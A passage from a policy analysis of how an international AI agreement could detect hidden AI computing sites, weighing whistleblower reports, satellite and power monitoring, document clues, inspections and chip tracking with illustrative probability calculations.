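The companies define contributors differently, and the lists probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. The lists are also a poor guide to how many people the smallest sites need, because they cover leading models intended for very large numbers of users. A project at a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could be much more modest and need far fewer people.

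Baker and colleagues warn that AI systems may reduce the number of people further by taking over engineering and research work. They expect some people to remain, including managers and those who build and maintain data centres. Investigators would then have fewer sources who could explain what the chips were doing, though about as many people might still know where the facility was.

### The chance of at least one report

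A simple formula shows how the number of insiders affects the chance of a report. Let *p* be the chance that one insider makes a useful report in a given year, *N* the number of insiders and *t* the number of years. If the insiders act independently:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* × *t*)

For example, if 20% of staff recognised the violation, 10% of those reported it in a given year and officials acted on a quarter of the reports, *p* would be 0.5%. Over two years, 200 insiders would then have about an 87% chance of producing at least one useful report, compared with about 10% for 10 insiders.

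With *p* at 0.5%, the formula also implies that a report becomes more likely than not after about 138 person-years. That is eight months for 200 insiders and almost 14 years for 10.

Both periods are far longer than the twelve days that Scher and colleagues calculate for a banned training run on 1,000 H100s. The chance of a report during those twelve days would be about 3% with 200 insiders and 0.2% with 10. But people may learn about a site long before it starts operating. If 200 people knew about it for a year before the first run, the chance of a report in that year would be about 63%.

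The 0.5% is only an illustration, and evidence from real secrets points to much lower rates. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes published a similar model and estimated the rate from three secrets that eventually came out, including the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance. He found a rate of about four in a million per person per year, more than a thousand times lower than 0.5%.

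The Soviet biological weapons programme gives a similar figure. If its main organisation, Biopreparat, averaged 20,000 employees over the 16 years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected, the rate was one such defection per 320,000 person-years, or about three per million person-years.

Neither estimate is reliable enough to apply directly to AI sites. Grimes used only secrets that had come out, which makes leaks look more common than they are. But he also counted whole workforces, including many people who would have known nothing, so the rate among those who did know must have been higher. Biopreparat's employees lived in a state that controlled foreign travel and punished disclosure severely, whereas a technician at a private company can change jobs or call a lawyer, and might earn a reward.

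The next table shows the chance of at least one report within two years at three very different rates. The lowest is Grimes's estimate.

| Insiders | *p* = 0.0004% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 2% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.04% | 10% | 39% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 33% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 86% | over 99.9% |

At the lowest rate, even a site with 1,000 insiders would probably stay secret, so size would make little practical difference. Size matters most at the intermediate rates. A government can't choose how many people work at a hidden site, but it may be able to make each of them more willing to report it.

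Baker and colleagues propose that AI companies and their suppliers regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectors control, where each person could speak privately. Because everyone would go, an employer couldn't tell who had reported something. This would work well for staff at known companies. But people who work only at an undeclared site would not be on anyone's list, so inspectors would have to rely on suppliers' employees who had heard about the site.

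The assumption that insiders act independently is also doubtful. People at the same site share an employer, have often passed the same vetting and face the same punishment for talking. They may all stay silent if the employer has chosen loyal staff or successfully frightened them, and if one of them loses trust in the employer, several others may have too.

Suppose that in half of all projects every insider has a 1% yearly chance of reporting, and that in the other half nobody would ever report. The average is still 0.5%, but with 200 insiders the chance of a report within two years falls from 87% to 49%, because adding insiders makes no difference in projects where nobody would report. With 10 insiders, the chance barely changes, from 9.5% to 9.1%. The simple formula therefore exaggerates the advantage of looking for large sites.

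### One small site or a network of them

Koopmanschap and Barten expect all information to become scarcer as facilities shrink. Baker and colleagues seem to disagree. They accept that inspections guided by satellite images and public information would work less well if a developer split its work among many smaller clusters. But they argue that whistleblower programmes and custody checks could still be effective, partly because splitting the work tends to involve more people.

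Much of the disagreement arises because the paired claims refer to different things. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a single facility with as few as 100 H100-equivalents. Baker and colleagues limit their report to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so the small clusters they discuss are parts of large projects.

The formula gives the same chance of at least one report for one large site and for a network of smaller sites with the same total staff. If the 200 insiders in the earlier example work at 20 sites with 10 people each, any particular site has only about a 10% chance of being reported within two years. The chance that somebody reports at least one of the 20 is still 87%. That chance is higher if splitting the work requires additional staff or suppliers.

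The same reasoning applies to custody checks. If 100,000 registered chips are missing, inspectors are as likely to notice the shortfall when the chips are spread across 100 buildings as when they are all in one. A single site with 100 chips is much harder to detect this way because so few chips are missing.

Some public records cover only individual sites above a threshold. If every site in a network is below the limit, none of them has to report, however large the network is. The Commerce Department's November rule corrects this on paper by adding linked sites together, but officials can add up only the sites they know about.

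A report also reveals less about a network than about a single large site, where all the chips are in one place. In the example with 20 sites, insiders would report about two on average within two years, and the other 18 could keep operating. Baker and colleagues are therefore right that the network remains exposed to a first report, but that report might lead to only a twentieth of its computing capacity.

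After investigators locate one site, how much more they find depends on what it shares with the others. If the sites have the same supplier, lender or owner, the first address could give investigators a reason to demand that company's records. An owner could limit the number of insiders by having the same technicians look after several sites, but each technician would then know several addresses.

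## Can information gathering find what physical detection misses?

A technician's tip is most useful for a site that nobody could have found from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find unconcealed sites down to about 10 MW of IT power, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Documents and people would have to reveal smaller or concealed sites.

### What satellites and power records miss

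The 10 MW limit rests on one study. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier to pick out data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Clymer described the smallest in his notes as a small university cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten, who report these results, don't give the total sample size, so the perfect score above 10 MW could come from a few sites or from hundreds. Four misses are also weak evidence of complete failure, because a classifier that could find half the sites that small would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier may well work on sites somewhat smaller than 10 MW.

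Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single study can show detection is possible at 10 MW but can't establish the smallest site anyone could detect. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' satellite study doesn't settle the question, because it deals mainly with sites of at least 50–100 MW. It excluded smaller ones partly because they may occupy existing buildings or city centres and lack clear visual signs.

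The main visual sign is cooling equipment. A 10 MW site can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs several cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is a good reason to look closer.

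At 1 MW, equipment makers' standard designs use air-cooled chillers instead. These are long boxes on a roof or a concrete pad, and hospitals and hotels have them too. A chiller on a small building is at least a weak clue, although Koopmanschap and Barten call chillers unremarkable on a small or mid-size building. By their own figures, only 3% of American commercial buildings have central chillers, and those buildings contain 19% of the floor space, so on average they are about six times the size of a typical commercial building. But 3% of the country's millions of commercial buildings is still well over 100,000 places to check.

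A 100 kW facility doesn't stand out from the outside. It fits in a container, and its outdoor condensers look like the packaged air-conditioning units on 43% of American commercial buildings. Drones and aircraft can show finer detail than satellites and photograph a building from the side, but they also show only the exterior.

Power monitoring means searching utility records for a high load that barely changes between day and night. A 10 MW load like this is visible to a utility, but it could also come from a smelter, chip factory, paper mill, large hospital or cryptocurrency mine, some of which use up to 500 MW. At 1 MW, searchers would also have to consider supermarkets, cold stores and telephone exchanges. At 100 kW, the load could belong to any of a great many mid-size businesses.

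Even a search limited to data centres would produce long lists. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that lowering the minimum size from 10 MW to 0.1 MW would make the list 8 to 90 times as long. They gave no count for a 1 MW minimum. Their figures predate most of today's large AI sites and probably leave out some companies' private data centres and some Chinese facilities.

Utility records also cover only the electricity that utilities supply. The tents at Meta's Prometheus site run on their own gas plants, so a search of grid customers would miss them even though Meta has not hidden them.

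Visual detection and power monitoring both fail at small sites. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so a site that draws little power also needs little visible cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the two methods as independent because a building that looks ordinary may still use far too much electricity, but that applies to large sites.

### What documents have found at this size

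Documents have revealed quantities of chips far too small for a satellite to detect. The C4ADS study of Chinese procurement contracts found 56 restricted chips at institutions in six cities. The loan filing that Bloomberg traced to a data centre in Shanghai identified one rack of 72 chips, roughly 180 H100-equivalents. The data centre was large enough to see from above, but an image could not have shown what was in the rack.

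But in both cases someone had filed an accurate document naming the chips, and an owner hiding the chips would avoid doing that. Larger surveys have a similar limitation. Strider, a commercial intelligence company, identified 207 AI data centres owned by Chinese organisations, of which 106 were operating. The list is useful, but it covers announced and operating sites, and nothing suggests that their owners had kept them secret.

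Public sources can also miss larger sites than satellites do. Epoch AI has warned that some data centres are so obscure that no news report, rumour or existing database mentions them. According to 404 Media, it adds that many sites below 100 MW could together contain a lot of AI computing capacity. A 50 MW site is five times the minimum size that satellites can reliably detect, yet researchers who start from news stories may never hear of it. A systematic search of satellite images could find sites of this size that information gathering misses.

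Epoch AI's researchers can check permits when satellite images don't give them a site's address, but only because they already know the site exists. Someone looking for a hidden site has to narrow down a long list of buildings.

### How clues combine

Suppose one hidden site sits among 10,000 buildings. An automated search of satellite images flags 80% of real sites and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary buildings. Investigators then look for clues such as an unexplained chip delivery or a technician's report. Each clue turns up at 50% of real sites and 1% of ordinary buildings, so it is 50 times as likely at a real site. These numbers are illustrative.

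The odds that a building is the hidden site (the chance that it is, divided by the chance that it isn't) change with each clue:

new odds = old odds × chance of the clue at a real site ÷ chance of the clue at an ordinary building

| Stage | Hidden sites left, on average | Ordinary buildings left, on average | Chance that a remaining building is the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 1 | 9,999 | 0.01% |
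| After the image search | 0.8 | 200 | 0.4% |
| After one further clue | 0.4 | 2 | 17% |
| After a second clue | 0.2 | 0.02 | 91% |

About 200 of the buildings the image search flags are false positives, even though the search sounds accurate. Checking for one independent clue reduces those 200 to two, and checking for a second makes the investigators fairly sure that a building still on the list is an AI computing facility.

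The second column shows that investigators who insist on both clues have only a 20% chance of finding the site, because each clue is missing at half of real sites. They would do better to inspect every building with one clue, which takes two or three visits on average and doubles their chance of success to 40%. Clues don't have to prove anything before an inspection, as long as they make the list of buildings short enough to visit.

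The 91% also depends on the two clues being independent. Suppose the first clue is the technician's report and the second is a newspaper article based entirely on the same technician's account. The article adds no information, so the chance is still 17%, but investigators who counted it as a separate clue would believe it was 91%. American officials made this kind of mistake with some of the evidence on Iraq's supposed mobile weapons laboratories.

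Partial overlap between sources weakens the evidence nearly as much as complete overlap. If half of the second source's reports just repeat the first source, and investigators can't tell which ones, two matching reports raise the chance only from 17% to about 23%. Investigators therefore need to know where each report came from, which is difficult when agencies hide their sources from one another. Documents can overlap too. For example, the entries on a map of data centres may have been copied from permits that an investigator has already read.

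Investigators can't start with an image search if satellites can't distinguish a site from other buildings. With the same illustrative numbers, the probability that a building is an AI computing facility would then be 0.5% after one clue, 20% after two, and 93% after three. In this example, the image search narrows the field about as much as one good clue, so finding a small site takes roughly one more clue than finding a large one. But small sites also produce fewer clues, since they have fewer suppliers and less paperwork.

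A tip with an address can spare investigators most of this work, because they don't have to search 10,000 buildings. The chance that the named building is the site depends mainly on what share of such tips are right. If one in 50 were right, the building would start with a 2% chance. That is five times the chance for a building flagged by the image search, but still far from proof.

### From a tip to proof

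A satellite image is usually the cheapest first check. According to the Federation of American Scientists, commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and older ones may be free. Covering an area the size of the Malaysian state of Johor, about 20,000 square kilometres, would cost at least $300,000. Images of a single address cost almost nothing by comparison, so investigators can afford the sharpest ones, taken on several dates.

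Images with a resolution of 50 centimetres show most features of a large data centre, but seeing the small fans on air-cooled chillers generally requires better than 30 centimetres. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, and in hot countries electrical substations may be too. Older images can be more informative than recent ones, because investigators can check whether new cooling equipment or generators appeared when a source said the chips arrived.

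An intelligence agency that learns of a site from a secret source can also publish a commercial image of it without revealing the source. For a site of 1 MW or less, though, the image may show nothing that would persuade anyone else.

The next steps require more access. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) divides methods into three groups: those that need little or no access to the suspected state, those that need its approval, and those that depend on rules about the chips themselves. The table shows where consent would be needed in following up a tip about one building.

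| Step | What it can add | Does the host state have to agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Cooling, generators and construction dates | No |
| Public filings and foreign suppliers' records | The owner, the equipment and perhaps the chips | No, though the suppliers' own governments may have to help |
| Flights over the site | Finer detail and heat | Yes, for access to its airspace |
| Utility records | How much power the building uses and when | Yes, in practice |
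| Sensors near the building | Vibration, noise and electromagnetic signals | Usually |
| Challenge inspection | The number, type and identity of the chips | Yes |

Sensors are useful mainly for confirming a suspicion, because someone has to place them close to the building. They may help with underground sites, where cameras reveal little. Monitoring a site's internet traffic is less promising, since most of the distinctive traffic in a training run stays inside the building.

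Normally, only a challenge inspection can settle the matter. Inspectors arrive at short notice, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the owner's declaration or the chip registry. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such inspections. The exceptions are *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, although both would set limits low enough to require searching for small sites.

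A state can consent to challenge inspections in advance, when it joins an agreement, but inspectors still need it to let them in when they arrive. Inspectors reached Natanz about six months after it was exposed. A delay that long would do more harm at an AI site than it did at Natanz, because the owner could use the time to finish a banned training run and remove every chip.

How much inspectors can prove by finding chips also depends on what the agreement forbids. If owners have to declare all large groups of chips, an undeclared group is a violation whether or not the chips are switched on. If the agreement bans only the training of new AI systems and lets people keep using existing ones, a hall full of working chips is weak evidence of a violation. Inspectors would then need logs or measurements from the chips to learn what the chips had been used for.

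A state may refuse. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could define refusal as a violation in itself, and that other states could presume it indicates a more serious one, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Such a rule would also make refusals more informative. Suppose a guilty state refuses 90% of the time, and an innocent one that wants to protect military secrets refuses 30% of the time. A refusal would raise the estimated probability of guilt from 17% to about 38%. If penalties for refusing cut the innocent state's rate to 5%, a refusal would raise that probability to about 78%.

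Export-control officials face a simpler version of this problem when they check where exported chips are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends investigating whenever a check suggests a violation, and taking enforcement action only if the investigation confirms it. In the OBON case, for example, the company's lack of data centre capacity was a strong clue but didn't reveal where the servers were.

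### Where each method stops working

Koopmanschap and Barten rate each way of finding hidden sites for four sizes of site, first assuming the owner is not deliberately hiding the site and then assuming the owner is. They rate the physical methods as follows.

| Method and condition | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, no concealment | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
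| Satellites, active concealment | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones, no concealment | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones, active concealment | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Power monitoring, no concealment | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
| Power monitoring, active concealment | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

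Aircraft and power records could reveal sites as small as 1,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, but both methods need the host state's cooperation. Satellites don't need it, but they can only detect larger sites. Small sites are therefore the hardest to find without the state's help.

The three methods no longer differ when a site is concealed. All would only partly work at 100,000 H100-equivalents and would fail at every smaller size shown. These ratings are much less certain than those for unconcealed sites, because Clymer's test did not involve deliberately hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which could stop a search before technical limits do.

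They put permits, sales records, human intelligence and the other information sources in one category and expect it to reveal less about smaller sites, but size affects these sources differently. Public records cover only sites above a legal threshold, while a technician who has worked at a site just below it could report that site as easily as a larger one. Information gathering therefore has no single size at which it stops working. Its success at any size depends on whether a relevant record or person exists and whether investigators can reach them.

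In *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), an online summary of their paper, Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments could probably enforce a pause in AI development for as long as a forbidden training run needed more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They add that active concealment could raise that number.

The 10,000-chip figure is a reasonable guide to which buildings satellites can find, but a poor guide to which training runs an agreement could prevent, because the size of a run doesn't determine how many chips it needs at one time. If 10,000 chips can finish a run in one month, 1,000 of the same chips could finish it in ten months at the same efficiency, and satellites would probably miss the smaller site. A violator willing to wait could therefore avoid detection unless investigators found the site by other means during those ten months. A developer could also split the run among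 several smaller sites.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart would avoid much of this search by tracking chips from the factory. They give four reasons. Secret data centres may be hard to detect. Developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, so a single building matters less. Chips are more closely connected than buildings to the AI work that an agreement would regulate. Few companies make chips, so governments could monitor production. In practice, Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and data centres, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

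Tracking could start with inspectors visiting each declared data centre, counting its chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. This needs physical access but no new technology. A more advanced method would confirm a chip's location by timing its replies to messages from servers around the world. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be no more than about 200 km from the server.

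That would show which region a chip was in but not which building, so investigators looking for a missing chip would still need an address from another source. It would also work only if the chip protected its private key, the secret code that proves its identity. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering first.

When a state refuses to cooperate, chip tracking has a major advantage over searching for buildings, because governments that host the chip factories can record what leaves them even if the buyer's government objects. Inspectors need the uncooperative state's consent only to see the chips in place. This advantage doesn't extend to chips that a country makes for itself, so monitoring factories in Taiwan would not help find a hidden site full of Huawei chips made in China.

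The greatest weakness is the chips sold before tracking begins. Scher and Thiergart's approach requires officials to locate chips at some starting point and monitor them afterward. Officials can register new chips as they leave the factory, but for older ones they depend on owners' declarations and inspections, so they still have to find whatever the owners leave out. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that if tracking of new chips worked perfectly, investigators would have to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began.

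That one search would be large. The world's stock is now very roughly 33 million H100-equivalents. Suppose 1% of it has broken down or been scrapped without any record. Officials who compared production with declarations would find 330,000 H100-equivalents missing, enough for 330 sites with 1,000 each, and couldn't tell how many still worked. Chips that have already been smuggled, and chips whose owners are unknown, would add to the uncertainty.

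The longer tracking takes to start, the more hardware investigators have to find. Owners added about 13.5 million H100-equivalents in 2025. At that rate, each month of delay adds another 1.1 million that nobody has tracked.

Old chips become less important to anyone trying to build the most advanced AI. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the United Nations' scientific advisers, estimates that the computing used for advanced training has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. At that rate, a leading project would need 16 times as much computing after two years, and a hidden stock of old chips would soon be too small. But the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations would stay the same. A thousand working H100s could still complete a run of that size years after tracking began, and better algorithms might make the resulting model more capable.

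Tracking chips is therefore the better way to prevent new hidden sites, but it can't replace the search for existing ones. It would make that search easier, because officials could match each known site to registered chips and concentrate on what was left.

### Private violators

Information gathering is most likely to succeed against a private violator in a country that enforces the rules. The government can demand utility records, question suppliers and search the building without another state's permission. A company that wants to run 1,000 H100-equivalents also needs someone to sell it the chips, somewhere to put them and about 1 MW of power, so several outsiders will have some of the evidence.

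The Taiwanese smuggling case was about this size, at roughly 1,500 H100-equivalents. Satellites could not have reliably found a site holding those servers. Prosecutors exposed the smuggling, but the public reports don't show that they found the data centre where the servers ended up.

At 1,000 H100-equivalents, documents and insiders could plausibly reveal many private sites that physical detection would miss. At 100, the purchase looks like any other company's and the power use doesn't stand out at all, so investigators would probably need a report from someone who knew about the site. At either size, investigators might be too late to stop the first training run.

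### States that cooperate

A cooperating state has the different problem of showing that nobody on its territory is hiding a site. It can open its utility and customs records and allow flights and inspections, so investigators could use every method in the tables above. But inspecting only the sites on its official list would not reveal undeclared ones.

Investigators could estimate how many sites they have missed by comparing lists made for different purposes. Suppose they find 400 probable data centres of a certain size in utility records and 300 in cooling suppliers' records, with 240 on both lists. The suppliers' list then contains 60% of the sites on the utilities' list. If it also contains 60% of all sites, the true total is about 500. The two lists together include 460, so about 40 sites are on neither.

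total number of sites = sites on the first list × sites on the second list ÷ sites on both

These numbers are illustrative, and the method assumes that being on one list makes a site neither more nor less likely to be on the other. An owner who avoids one kind of record probably avoids the other too, in which case the formula would underestimate the total. The method therefore works better for sites that officials have overlooked than for sites that someone is hiding. It would still give inspectors a rough idea of how much searching remained, which they couldn't get from inspecting the declared sites, even if every one passed.

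Other countries would still have to trust the lists. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how countries such as the United States and China would check that each was enforcing the rules properly at home. It would help to let foreign inspectors choose which records to compare with the original files. Sales records from suppliers in other countries would also help.

### States that hide a site

If the state itself is hiding the site, it can refuse to allow flights and inspections and withhold utility data. Outsiders then have only satellites, foreign suppliers' records, and whatever their intelligence agencies can learn. Even a concealed site of 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection, and smaller ones would be harder to find.

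Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three of six main layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others. They class satellite images and public information as less robust supplements. Koopmanschap and Barten, however, regard satellites as the best first filter for large sites. The two views differ partly because Baker and colleagues also want to verify what a site's chips are doing, and satellites can find the building but can't show that.

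Baker and colleagues are unsure how effective whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies would be. Whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved in the violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie. Intelligence agencies may be able to act without the other state's permission, but third parties would find their claims hard to check. In the weapons programmes of earlier decades, such sources exposed some very well-kept secrets, though often after years.

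Information gathering could find a state's hidden site that satellites had missed, but nobody could count on it. A lack of reports would also be only weak evidence that no such site exists. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a state has a hidden site, and a 30% chance that their sources would expose it within a year if it existed. After a year without any report, the chance that the state has a hidden site would fall only to about 15%. For it to fall to 5%, the sources would need about a 79% chance of exposing a real site within the year, which is far higher than the history of secret weapons programmes gives reason to expect.
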